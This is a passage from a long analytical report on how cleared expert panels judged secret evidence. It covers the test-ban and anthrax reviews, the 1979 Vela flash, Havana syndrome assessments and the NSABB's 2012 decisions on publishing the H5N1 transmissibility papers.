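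In 2009, its first year in office, the Obama administration asked the Academies to update a 2002 study of the nuclear test ban treaty, which the Senate had rejected in 1999. The public report came out on 30 March 2012, in the administration's fourth year, according to Corden, who reviewed it in an article on the treaty. Those roughly three years included both the study and the security review, so they are only an upper bound on the delay that secrecy could have caused.

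The committee found that the United States could maintain its weapons without nuclear tests if it paid for the necessary staff and facilities. It also saw limited value for the United States in hydronuclear tests, as JASON had in 1995. The delay probably did little damage to these conclusions, because warheads and seismometers change slowly. A similar delay would do more damage to a report on a fast-changing technology.

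The committee also found a useful way to publish a cautious estimate of detection capability without revealing what secret monitoring equipment could do. Counting only the international monitoring system and other open networks, it calculated that a country testing in an underground cavity would have to keep the explosion below one kiloton to hold the chance of detection to 10 per cent. Corden notes that the real chance was probably higher, because the United States also has its own monitoring equipment.

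### New evidence after the draft

Unlike Homeland Security, which answered a critical draft mainly with arguments, the FBI answered one with new evidence. The FBI had asked the Academies to review the science behind its investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Investigators had traced the anthrax to a flask in the care of Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The committee assessed the scientific methods and did not judge his guilt.

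In late 2010, after seeing the draft report, the FBI gave the committee hundreds of pages of documents it had not received before. The committee delayed publication to study them and meet officials again. It also learned late about tests for anthrax on samples from an overseas site, and received too little information to evaluate the tests properly.

The National Academies committee that reviewed the FBI's anthrax investigation concluded in February 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It found the link to the flask identified as the source weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The committee wrote its first full draft without some evidence the FBI already held, and the documents it received later did not establish the government's stronger claim. Even a committee that asks for everything relevant may not know enough to notice what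 is missing.

### Money and independence since 2025

The Academies had long depended on federal agencies for much of their income. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled dozens of their contracts, and the Academies cut staff. That summer they used their own money for a rapid review of the evidence on greenhouse gases and public health, after the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to withdraw its finding that the gases are harmful. Private funds can let a committee choose its own question, but the agency still controls access to secret files, as the beam weapons study showed.

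The Academies also published a study in March 2025 on AI in the life sciences, including its possible use in making biological weapons. Unlike the bioterrorism review, it did not audit a secret assessment. The committee found that AI tools could help design relatively simple molecules such as toxins but that none could design a new virus. Six months later, researchers in California reported using AI to write working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria.

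## When cleared panels disagreed: the 1979 Vela flash and Havana syndrome

Most of the panels described so far were the only outside group to see the secret material, so nobody could tell whether a second panel would have agreed. Several groups studied each of two other episodes. In 1979 an American satellite recorded what looked like a nuclear explosion over a remote ocean, and from 2016 American officials abroad reported sudden, unexplained illnesses. The groups reached different conclusions about each episode, some because they had seen different evidence or were answering different questions, and others because they weighed the same facts differently.

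### A double flash over the southern ocean

On 22 September 1979, Vela 6911, a satellite built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash of light from somewhere in a region about 3,000 miles across that included the South Atlantic, the southern tip of Africa and part of the Indian Ocean. According to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006), Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, and later data had confirmed every one as a nuclear explosion.

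*The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (Wright and De Geer, 2017) explains why a nuclear explosion in air flashes twice. The fireball first brightens as it grows, then dims as the shock front around it cools and hides the hotter gas inside. As the front expands, it becomes transparent, and light from the interior escapes in a second peak. This peak lasts about 100 times as long as the first and carries 99 per cent of the energy. The timing depends on the size of the explosion. In 1979 the dip came after 5 milliseconds and the second peak after 53, which pointed to a small weapon of perhaps 1.5 to 2 kilotons.

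The satellite had two light sensors, one more sensitive than the other, and the relation between their readings should have stayed the same. If one sensor read 20 when the other read 10, the second should have read 10 again whenever the first returned to 20. This held during the first flash but not during the second. A distant explosion should look the same to both sensors, but a small object close to the satellite would cross their fields of view differently. The mismatch therefore suggested that the light might have come from something nearby.

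### The Ruina panel

The CIA first consulted three scientists: Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos; Stephen Lukasik, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency; and Richard Garwin, who later worked on JASON's study of nuclear testing. They found the signal consistent with a nuclear explosion, but noted that the sensors were "less self-consistent than usual", according to a memo published by the National Security Archive. Garwin was willing to bet two to one on an explosion. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) reports that he also suggested that a larger group of sceptical experts examine whether natural events could have produced the readings.

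In late October the president's science adviser, Frank Press, appointed eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT. They included Garwin, the physicists Wolfgang Panofsky and Richard Muller, and Luis Alvarez, a Nobel prizewinner. Press asked them to review any data that might show whether the signal came from a nuclear explosion, and to consider whether a satellite malfunction or a natural event could have caused it. They were to judge only the technical evidence, so they did not have to say which country might have tested a weapon.

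The panel met three times and heard from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Naval Research Laboratory and others. In January 1980 it said it could not determine what had caused the signal. In its final report, dated 23 May, the panel concluded that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear explosion", although it could not calculate the odds. It thought a small meteoroid might have hit the satellite and knocked loose particles that reflected sunlight into the sensors. One member told *Science* that the panel at first thought the odds were four to one in favour of an explosion, but by the end thought they were four to one against.

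### Opposite readings of the same signal

Scientists at the weapons laboratories studied the same sensor readings and mostly disagreed with the panel. At Sandia, G. H. Mauth found them "fully consistent" with a small nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Henry Horak of Los Alamos saw strong evidence of one. Mission Research Corporation, an Air Force contractor, judged an explosion much more likely than any other cause and found serious flaws in the meteoroid theory.

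The panel had reason to consider unusual natural causes. Lightning, cosmic particles and sunlight had triggered the Vela sensors hundreds of thousands of times, and roughly a hundred signals, which scientists called the "zoo", remained unexplained. Vela 6911 was also ten years old and more than two years past its design life. A physicist could reasonably suspect that a signal on which its sensors disagreed was another zoo event.

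Critics replied that the meteoroid explanation required an extraordinary coincidence. SRI International calculated that two passing meteoroids would imitate the signal about once in a billion years. The DIA, drawing on SRI's work, put the chance that a single meteoroid had caused it at less than one in 100 billion. These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because SRI's study was rushed, SRI thought other meteoroid models deserved attention, and nobody had modelled the panel's preferred explanation, a cloud of debris. Ruling out one natural cause also does not show that a test took place, because there might have been another.

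Wright and De Geer raised a more damaging objection. Because of a memory fault, Vela 6911 lost the second half of every recording it made of a nuclear explosion between July 1972 and March 1978. By the time of the 1979 flash, it had gone more than seven years without capturing a confirmed explosion in full with both sensors, and the panel's report did not mention this. The panel had compared the flash with 12 earlier explosions and found no similar mismatch, but it had cut off those recordings at the point where background light usually began to disturb the sensors. During a French test in 1974, the readings from a Vela satellite's two sensors also drifted apart, starting after about a tenth of a second.

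The satellite's shape was another problem for the meteoroid theory. Solar panels covered 24 of its 26 sides, and only the six nearest the sensors could have sent debris promptly into view. Most debris from a brittle solar panel flies off at right angles to the surface, which would have carried it away from the sensors.

Wright and De Geer's statistical argument is less convincing. Of 83 zoo events, 39 were dim enough to resemble the 1979 flash and three lasted longer than a tenth of a second. If brightness and duration are independent, about 1.7 per cent of zoo events, or one in 59, should have both properties. The paper gives the figure as one in 5,000, apparently by mistake. One in 59 is not very remarkable in a collection of about a hundred events. The stronger evidence is that no zoo event had a first peak resembling that of a confirmed explosion.

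Their own explanation also requires the satellite to have behaved oddly. The second peak came after about a twentieth of a second, so the background disturbance must have begun earlier than in the French test, or taken an unusual form. They point to later tests in which the satellite behaved similarly. Odd behaviour from an ageing instrument is more plausible than a perfectly placed cloud of debris, but the case still depends on judging which unusual event was more likely.

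### The Navy's report arrives too late

The panel also lacked some of the evidence. The Naval Research Laboratory had analysed recordings from underwater microphones, which can pick up sound from across an ocean. Jack Varona, a senior DIA official, said in June 1980 that the recordings contained signals "unique to nuclear shots in a maritime environment". The laboratory traced the signals to shallow water near the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. It sent its roughly 300-page report to the White House on 30 June, more than five weeks after the date on the panel's report.

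The panel had received some of the Navy's early results, and laboratory staff briefed it again in December, but its published verdict did not change. Alan Berman, the laboratory's director, complained that the members did not understand how sound travels underwater. Garwin (2019), in *More from a Ruina-panel Member*, answered that he had chaired a presidential panel on anti-submarine warfare for 16 years. But he wished the panel had received the full Navy report, and wrote that, if he could read it, he "might well recognize" the event as a nuclear explosion.

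Garwin never got to review the Navy's work because of the rules on access. Only some members of the panel had the extensive clearances needed to see data from intelligence satellites. Members of a temporary panel also generally lose their need to know when they submit their report, whereas government scientists may keep seeing new material. Garwin said he would have welcomed an invitation to review the Navy's work at any time since 1980. The Navy's report was still classified when he wrote this, so outsiders could not settle the question for him.

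The evidence of radioactive fallout was also mixed. Air Force planes found none, and New Zealand scientists withdrew a report of fallout in rainwater because their samples were contaminated. But the thyroid glands of sheep slaughtered near Melbourne in October 1979 contained unusually high levels of iodine-131, a product of nuclear fission. Half of it decays in about eight days, so the source had to be recent. The sheep had grazed where rain fell on 26 and 27 September. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018) found the iodine consistent with fallout from a small test in the southern Indian Ocean.

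Panofsky had dismissed this evidence after visiting the laboratory that tested the glands. He reported that its detector had no shielding and that packages carried by passers-by could set it off. In a passage that Garwin copied into his notes, De Geer and Wright reply that Panofsky had seen an alarm that warned staff when someone brought radioactive material into the room, and that the detector used for the glands sat behind four inches of lead. The panel could probably have corrected this mistake by showing the laboratory a draft.

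De Geer and Wright conclude that the light, sound and iodine together strongly indicate an explosion. The three are more persuasive together than any one alone because they could be traced to a similar time and place. But the sound recordings are secret, so De Geer and Wright rely on declassified letters and reports that describe the Navy's analysis. Garwin thought such an analysis needed detailed scrutiny before anyone accepted it.

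### Assuming the answer

Some of the official studies differed because officials had commissioned them to answer different questions. The US Director of Central Intelligence's *Interagency Intelligence Memorandum* (1979) assumed, as the National Security Council had requested, that the flash was a nuclear explosion, and mostly considered who might have been responsible. It therefore does not count as a separate finding that a nuclear test took place.

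Ruina may have started from the opposite direction. At a 2019 conference of participants, Alden Mullins, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalled a 1985 conversation with him, according to Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*. Ruina told Mullins the panel had thought both a meteoroid and a nuclear weapon unlikely. Mullins asked why it had not listed probabilities that added up to one. Ruina replied that his job was to see whether there was "any other explanation than a nuclear explosion".

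Muller objected that this remark did not represent the rest of the panel. The panel's charter was also broader, since it required members to review all data that could verify the signal. If Ruina did see his task this way, however, he had set the panel an easier question, because showing that something else could have caused a flash takes much less evidence than showing that something else probably did.

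### Was the verdict political?

President Carter had good reason to hope that the flash was natural. The main suspects were Israel and South Africa, acting separately or together. Six months earlier, Carter had overseen the signing of a peace treaty between Israel and Egypt, and a confirmed Israeli test could have forced him to choose between imposing sanctions on Israel and ignoring American law. Leonard Weiss, a Senate aide, recalled a senior State Department official warning him that his reputation would be destroyed if he kept calling the event a nuclear test.

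Varona called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". Press, who appointed the panel, had chosen a friend and former MIT colleague to lead it. The verdict was also useful to the State Department, which decided after the panel's first findings in January 1980 to make another attempt at a nuclear agreement with South Africa.

The surviving members denied that anyone had pressed them. Garwin wrote that the members he knew well would have resigned rather than slant their findings, and Muller called the idea laughable. Other officials independently reached conclusions similar to the panel's. John Deutch, then under secretary of energy, still thought in 2019 that there had been no test, partly because a search of intercepted communications had found nothing. Ruina also gave the government information that suggested a test. In February 1980 he passed on what an Israeli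 missile engineer at MIT had told him about possible Israeli involvement, but officials dismissed it as speculative.

John Despres, who was the CIA's national intelligence officer for nonproliferation, offered the most plausible account. He said nobody needed to apply pressure, because the government wanted more proof before acting than the intelligence could provide. Under that standard, a panel of honest scientists who found the evidence inconclusive would give the White House sufficient reason not to act. No evidence has emerged that anyone told a panel member what to conclude.

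President Carter seems not to have relied on the panel. On 27 February 1980, between the panel's first findings and its final report, he wrote in his diary of a "growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a weapon. His CIA director, Stansfield Turner, later said he had never taken the panel seriously. The panel's verdict served as the semi-official White House position even though many of the best-informed officials rejected it.

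The public saw more of the panel's case than of the case against it. The White House released a lightly redacted version of the panel's report in the summer of 1980, after newspapers reported the DIA's dissent, but several of the most detailed contrary studies stayed secret until about 2006. Recent research tends to support the view that the flash was a nuclear test, though no government has admitted to conducting one.

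### Five answers on Havana syndrome

In late 2016, staff at the US embassy in Havana began to report a strange sound or pressure that seemed to come from one direction, followed by dizziness, headaches and difficulty concentrating. Officials in other countries later described similar episodes, and some suspected a secret weapon. The US government calls these episodes "anomalous health incidents".

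The State Department consulted JASON about Havana syndrome in 2018 and then a National Academies committee, which reported in 2020. Intelligence leaders convened their own expert panel, which published a summary of its findings in February 2022. Seven intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment in March 2023 and updated it in January 2025.

| Review | Question | Material | Conclusion | Stated confidence |
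|---|---|---|---|---|
| JASON, 2018 | What made the recorded sounds, and could the same source have caused the injuries? | Recordings from eight of the first 21 incidents | Insects made the sounds, and no single energy source explained both the sounds and the injuries | Insects "most likely" |
| National Academies, 2020 | What could explain the symptoms, and how should doctors respond? | Published research, and accounts from doctors and some patients, but no classified files | Directed pulses of radio-frequency energy | "Most plausible" of the causes considered |
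| Intelligence experts' panel, 2022 | What could physically cause such incidents? | More than 1,000 classified documents, with briefings and interviews | Pulsed electromagnetic energy could explain a subset of cases, as could ultrasound at close range | Plausible, with gaps in the information |
| Intelligence agencies, 2023 | Was a foreign adversary responsible? | Intelligence reports, case investigations and medical findings | "Very unlikely", in the view of five agencies | Moderate, or moderate to high, among the five |
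| Intelligence agencies, 2025 | The same, with more attention to whether such a weapon existed | The earlier material and newer intelligence | Five agencies kept their view, and two moved towards a possible weapon | Low for the two that moved |

JASON's finding is the easiest to reconcile with the others. Pulsed microwaves can make a person hear clicks by slightly heating tissue in the head, which sets off a pressure wave, but a telephone would not record that sound. If the recordings contain crickets, the officials may have recorded an ordinary noise while something silent affected them, or nothing may have affected them at all. JASON still considered microwaves highly unlikely, though it allowed that an adversary might have used a harmless sound to disguise another method of attack.

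Outsiders could test part of JASON's conclusion because the Associated Press had published one of the recordings. In January 2019 two biologists, Alexander Stubbs and Fernando Montealegre-Zapata, matched it to the call of the Indies short-tailed cricket, the same species JASON had identified in its secret report. The government did not release a redacted copy of that report until 2021.

The Academies committee worked without the classified evidence, including any intelligence that could show whether anyone owned a weapon that could cause the symptoms, so it was not a cleared panel in the sense used here. It compared radio-frequency energy with chemicals, infections, and psychological and social causes. It found radio-frequency energy the most plausible but could not rule out the others. The most plausible of a few explanations may still be improbable, so the committee's conclusion was weaker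 than many headlines suggested.

The 2022 panel did see secret material, and it again favoured pulsed energy. But David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, chaired both groups, so the second verdict was not fully independent of the first. The panel concentrated on cases with four "core characteristics", such as the sudden onset of sound or pressure and a strong sense of direction. One of the four was the absence of any known medical or environmental explanation. The panel found these cases hard to explain by ordinary causes, but it had chosen them partly for that reason.

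### Could a weapon do it, and did anyone use one?

The experts' panel and the 2023 assessment can both be right, despite seeming to contradict each other, because a device may be physically possible even if nobody has built or used it. The panel considered whether a concealable device could produce the core symptoms, and its remit did not cover who might be responsible. The agencies looked for an adversary with such a device and found no credible evidence of one. They attributed the symptoms mainly to existing medical conditions, ordinary illnesses and environmental factors.

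Medical studies published in 2024 partly supported the agencies. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health scanned the brains of 81 people who had reported incidents and 48 who had not, and found no significant differences between the groups. But the patients' symptoms were real and sometimes disabling, and a scan taken well after an incident may miss a temporary injury. The study also could not show what had happened to any one patient.

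The intelligence agencies had a stake in the findings. The CIA employed many of the patients, and some of them accused it of disbelieving them or delaying their treatment. In December 2024 a Republican-led House intelligence subcommittee said it was increasingly likely that a foreign adversary was behind some cases, and accused the agencies of poor analysis. Much of the evidence for that charge was also secret, so the public again had to decide which of two groups with access to believe.

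The 2025 update is the clearest example of agencies reaching different judgements. One agency saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a novel weapon to harm a small number of officials or their relatives. Another saw the same chance that a foreign actor had developed such a weapon, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported incidents. The other five still considered foreign responsibility very unlikely. All seven were contributing to the same assessment, so their disagreement probably came more from how they weighed reports of foreign weapons research than from what they had been asked.

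News reports in early 2026 reopened the question of what such a weapon could do. In January CNN reported that American agents had secretly bought a portable device that emits pulsed radio waves and contains some Russian parts. The Pentagon had tested it for more than a year, and officials disagreed about whether it was connected to the illnesses. The next month the Washington Post reported that a Norwegian government scientist, who doubted that such devices were harmful, had built one and tested it on himself in 2024. He developed neurological symptoms resembling some that American officials had described.

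A single test by a man who knew when the machine was on is weak evidence of a physical effect. If better experiments confirmed the effect, they would support the 2022 panel's view that pulsed energy could cause the core symptoms, but showing that anyone had aimed such a device at an American official would still require evidence about particular people and places.

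## The US biosecurity board and the bird flu papers

Officials usually ask a cleared panel to judge work that is already secret. In late 2011, however, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether parts of two unclassified bird flu studies should be made secret before journals published them. The board first advised withholding key details. Four months later, after new data and a classified briefing, it advised publication, although a third of the voting members still opposed publishing one of the papers.

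### A board that can only recommend

A National Academies committee led by Gerald Fink, a biologist at MIT, proposed the board. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, the committee met in 2002 and early 2003 to find ways to reduce the threat of bioterrorism without hindering biology. It listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, such as making a germ more virulent or a vaccine ineffective. The health department chartered the board in March 2004, and the first 23 members took their oath in June 2005, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The Scientist's *New US board for biosecurity* reports that the board relied from the start on voluntary guidelines rather than rules with penalties.

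Biologists call research "dual-use" if someone could use its results to cause harm. Almost any work on a microbe qualifies, so the board coined a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern", for work whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

The health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members, including microbiologists, doctors, lawyers and biodefence specialists. Federal agencies, including the office that oversees US intelligence, send non-voting members. The board's charter, reproduced on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, gives an NIH employee the power to call each meeting and approve its agenda. NIH also provides the staff, so it organised the review of both bird flu studies, which it had also funded.

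Intelligence officials briefed the board's members at the Secret level in 2012, so those who attended needed at least a Secret clearance. The board had no power to stop a paper. Its advice on the bird flu studies went to the NIH director and the health secretary, who would then consult the rest of the government, according to NIH's *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012). The board also could not choose its own subjects. Paul Keim, a microbiologist and then the acting chairman, joked to senators that it did whatever the administration asked and nothing else.

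### Two papers and a redaction

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that seldom infects people but often kills those it infects. By April 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had recorded 576 human cases since 2003, 339 of them fatal. The true death rate may have been lower, because doctors are more likely to test severely ill patients. The virus rarely passed between people, and scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals.

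Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. They hoped to learn which genetic changes health officials should watch for in nature. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

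The government gave the papers to the board in October 2011. At a hearing printed in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012), Keim said the members had voted unanimously in November against publishing the papers as written. He said they had split over whether to print the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. The government endorsed the board's advice in December and passed it to the authors and journals.

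The board had weighed a small chance of an enormous disaster against benefits it thought modest. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh, told the same hearing that seasonal flu can infect a billion people or more each year. He said a strain that spread as easily and killed 60 per cent of those infected would threaten hundreds of millions of lives, and one a hundred times less lethal would still threaten millions.

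### Sharing the missing details

The board's plan was to redact the papers and have the government give the missing details to researchers and health officials who needed them, but the government had no system for doing so.

By established practice, American officials either leave the results of research they fund open or classify them. Classification suited this case badly. Under the White House's secrecy order, officials may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security, and one of the teams was Dutch. Most of the people the research was meant to help also could not have read a classified paper, because health officials in the countries where H5N1 was circulating did not hold American clearances.

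A third system would have needed someone to decide who qualified, a law or contract binding recipients in many countries, and a way to stop them passing the details on. Restricting the details to a few recipients might exclude the laboratory that first encountered a dangerous strain, but sharing them with many would probably lead to a leak. Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, was discussing plans for such a system in January 2012, according to KFF Health News' *NIH Official Discusses Reaction To Bird Flu Studies, Development Of Publishing Mechanism* (2012). By April she was reporting that officials had concluded, after further discussion, that nobody could build it quickly, if at all.

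Another objection was diplomatic. Countries with outbreaks provide the virus samples and case reports that flu research depends on, and their governments might cooperate less if they thought the United States was withholding health information from them.

WHO held a meeting of researchers and officials in February 2012. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, represented the United States. He told the New York Times, in remarks quoted by the blog emptywheel, that there was a very strong but not unanimous consensus for giving scientists easy access to the information. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data at the meeting, clarified some points and then revised their papers. MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues* reports that Fauci asked the board to reconsider.

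### The votes in March

The board met in private on 29 and 30 March. Members read the revised papers, questioned Fouchier for more than two hours and heard from flu researchers, health officials, journal editors and intelligence officers. All 18 voting members supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper, largely because his team had worked with less virulent strains. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

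NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), a six-page public report, sets out the reasons on both sides.

| Issue in Fouchier's paper | The 12 in favour | The 6 against |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of misuse soon | Low, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly virulent and able to spread through the air | High, because they spread through the air and seemed as virulent as the natural strain |
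| Use to health officials | Could help them monitor outbreaks, assess strains and choose vaccines | Unlikely to help much soon, because natural viruses might evolve differently and monitoring was too slow |
| International cooperation | Withholding the data could damage it | Essential, but not enough to justify publication |

The majority said the board would have to reconsider if the authors added information that would help someone make a virus both highly virulent and able to spread through the air between mammals. The government accepted the board's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

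### Testing the reasons for the reversal

The board's first explanation was that the new data made the viruses look less dangerous. Fauci told senators that many people had wrongly believed that ferrets died after catching the altered virus through the air. Inglesby replied that the altered virus, like the natural one, still killed ferrets when researchers put it directly into their windpipes, so he saw no evidence that it would be milder in people. Both statements can be true, and Keim acknowledged that some of the data were less than definitive because the teams had used relatively few ferrets. The revised paper corrected a false impression, but the 12 board members in the majority and the 6 in the minority still disagreed about how virulent the virus was after reading it.

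The second explanation was that the mutations would be more useful to health officials than the board had thought, given new information about how H5N1 was evolving in the wild. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* noted that the board did not elaborate when it announced the vote. Inglesby doubted the benefit because monitoring programmes collected little genetic data and analysed very little of it in time to act. Even if they had spotted one of the mutations in a flock, the response would have been to cull the birds, as it already was for any H5N1 infection. Fauci answered that basic research often pays off only as knowledge accumulates. This is a fair defence of the experiments, but it gives weaker support to claims of urgent benefit.

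Patterson denied that the board had reversed itself, because it had judged the original papers in the autumn and the revised ones in March. She was right procedurally, but the revised papers still set out the data and methods, which the majority now thought safe to publish.

Keim also pointed to a new federal policy, issued on the first day of the meeting, that required agencies to look for dangerous experiments before and during research instead of at publication. Fauci's institute had already checked 381 outside grants and contracts in its portfolio and found ten projects of concern, seven of them on influenza. The policy may have reassured members about future experiments, but it did not make these two papers safer.

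The lack of a sharing system probably mattered more. In the autumn members could choose to share the details with selected people only, but by March they had to choose between giving them to everyone and giving them to no one. Some who would have preferred limited sharing may have voted for publication as the lesser harm. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because both papers faced the same obstacle and six members approved one and rejected the other. The majority still saw a need for limited sharing, since it expected other findings to emerge very soon that only selected people should see, and it urged the government to build a system before then.

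### A briefing taken on faith

The members also heard a classified briefing from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center. Keim could not give details, but he told senators that many members came away with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would very likely cause political trouble abroad. He thought the briefing greatly affected the members' decisions.

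The board could not check the officers' claim that terrorists would gain little from Fouchier's paper. The officers gave the briefing at the Secret level and said the supporting information was more highly classified. Most board members were academic scientists with little experience of intelligence, and Keim said they "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". They could question Fouchier about his ferret experiments, but they could not examine the data or assumptions behind the officers' claim. Reviewers of SKIPJACK had also relied on official briefings, but they could run the cipher.

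Fauci was not troubled, because he trusted the intelligence agencies to tell the board what it needed to know. Keim suspected that advisory boards would always have to accept some summaries at face value. The government could have reduced the problem by clearing two or three members to the higher level and letting them tell their colleagues whether the evidence supported the summary.

### Osterholm's letter

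Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. In April 2012 someone leaked a six-page letter he had sent to Patterson. He wrote that NIH staff and other officials had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", although he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises the letter. Osterholm's research centre publishes CIDRAP News, but the outlet covered the official reply at length.

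Osterholm's main complaint was about who spoke to the board. The experts who told it how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research themselves, so restrictions would have affected them too. Nobody working directly on bird flu control had tested the claim that knowing the mutations would improve monitoring. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete and useless he had heard, because it ignored the risk that careless or rogue scientists would repeat the work in unsafe laboratories. Maher points out in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that Osterholm did not oppose such research. Osterholm wanted the board to hear from experts with nothing to gain from its decision.

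CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) describes Patterson's point-by-point reply of 25 April. She said she had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March, and her staff could find no comments from Osterholm or any suggestions of other speakers. She also argued that an Agriculture Department official and a senior WHO official had represented the people who monitor and control H5N1, that the members were experts chosen to be impartial, and that Osterholm had presented some of the supposedly missing arguments. She could not discuss the content of the briefing, but wrote that many members had found it thorough. CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) quotes her as saying there was "no 'right answer'" towards which NIH tried to steer the board.

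Her reply answers the charge of manipulation well, but the speakers could have been one-sided without anyone intending it, and Keim agreed that they were. The main speakers were the two authors, who wanted to publish in prestigious journals, and a third scientist who collaborated with both teams. Keim argued that this did little harm because scientists are used to questioning interested colleagues. His argument is convincing for the experiments themselves, where members knew what to ask, but less convincing for disease monitoring in poor countries or terrorists' plans, where members depended much more on what speakers chose to tell them.

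### Judging open work instead of secret results

The board had to predict what would happen if everyone had the bird flu papers. This required judgements about terrorists, laboratory accidents and foreign governments, on which a virologist may have no special insight. A panel that audits a secret test has the opposite problem, because it must decide whether a result is correct when outsiders cannot see the evidence. Outside scientists could eventually read the evidence in the bird flu papers because the board recommended publishing it.

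The public learned more about the board's reasoning than it had about most panels'. The report gave the votes and the minority's reasons, whereas JASON's 1995 summary on nuclear testing recorded no individual views. Within about five weeks, the chairman had explained himself to the Senate, and a dissenter's letter and the official answer had appeared in the press. Readers could therefore see that the members disagreed about how virulent the altered virus was and that the chairman could not vouch for the intelligence. Only the classified briefing, which may have been decisive, remained secret.

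Nobody can say with confidence which side was right. No attack or outbreak has been publicly traced to either paper, but the six dissenters feared a rare disaster, and its absence so far is weak evidence against them. The first vote is even harder to assess because the government never acted on it. The journals already had both papers by the time the board received them, and officials cannot easily withdraw a paper once other people have copies. Keim mainly regretted that nobody had examined the experiments for danger much earlier.

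### New members, then new rules

After meeting in November 2012, the board did not meet again for almost two years, according to NIH's list of meetings. In July 2014, after a series of safety lapses at government laboratories, officials announced new members. The Scientist's *Government Cracks Down on Biosecurity* reported that 11 original members had lost their seats, including Osterholm. The changes removed many of the people who had learned from the H5N1 dispute, though no evidence has emerged that officials were punishing dissent, and some turnover was overdue on a nine-year-old board.

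In October 2014 the White House began a review of "gain-of-function" research, which gives a germ new or stronger abilities, and paused funding for some of it. The board, as the official adviser, set up two working groups, one to help design a study of risks and benefits and one to draft policy. A contractor, Gryphon Scientific, carried out the study. The National Academies held two workshops to gather other views (NSABB, 2016). In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small part of this research was risky enough to need extra review before the government funded it.

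The government largely followed that advice. In 2017 the White House issued guidance on such reviews, the health department set up a committee to carry them out, and NIH lifted the pause. Outsiders did not know who sat on the committee. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, it reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them.

In a March 2023 report, the board criticised this system. *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, from the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, reports that members found the rules too vague and NIH too slow to refer projects, and that they wanted broader coverage and more openness. The board, which had once relied on a secret briefing, also told the government that secret reviews were losing public trust.

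The Biden administration adopted much of this in a single 2024 policy. It was due to replace four earlier documents on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research, directing agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" work and to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. Officials released the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months after the deadline.

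The 2026 policy bans federal funding for defined categories of research, whatever the expected benefit. This settles an argument from the 2012 hearing, where Inglesby wanted the government to decide whether some experiments should never take place. Fauci agreed that a few were better left undone but preferred to weigh each case, and a Homeland Security official warned that someone would always find a way around a fixed rule.

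### Five members and an AI assignment

The board has had little visible part in these changes. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) announced in January 2025 that the health department had made Rachel Levinson, a research administrator at Arizona State University, the board's new chair. On 1 September 2026, NIH's page for the board listed no meeting after 21 November 2024 and named five voting members out of a possible 25. A quorum is a majority of appointed members, so three people could hold a valid meeting and two of them could carry a vote.

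The page also still carried a charter filed on 7 April 2024, which would have expired two years later unless the government renewed it. The charter put the board's annual cost at about $147,000, plus a fifth of one employee's time. Federal law requires the health department to have the board, so an expired charter would not abolish it, but the law does not guarantee that anyone will ask for its advice. Other bodies seem to be taking over the review of individual projects. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) promises a "public-facing independent third-party review body" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, and Infection Control Today (2026) describes a new federal oversight board that will examine risky proposals before agencies fund them.

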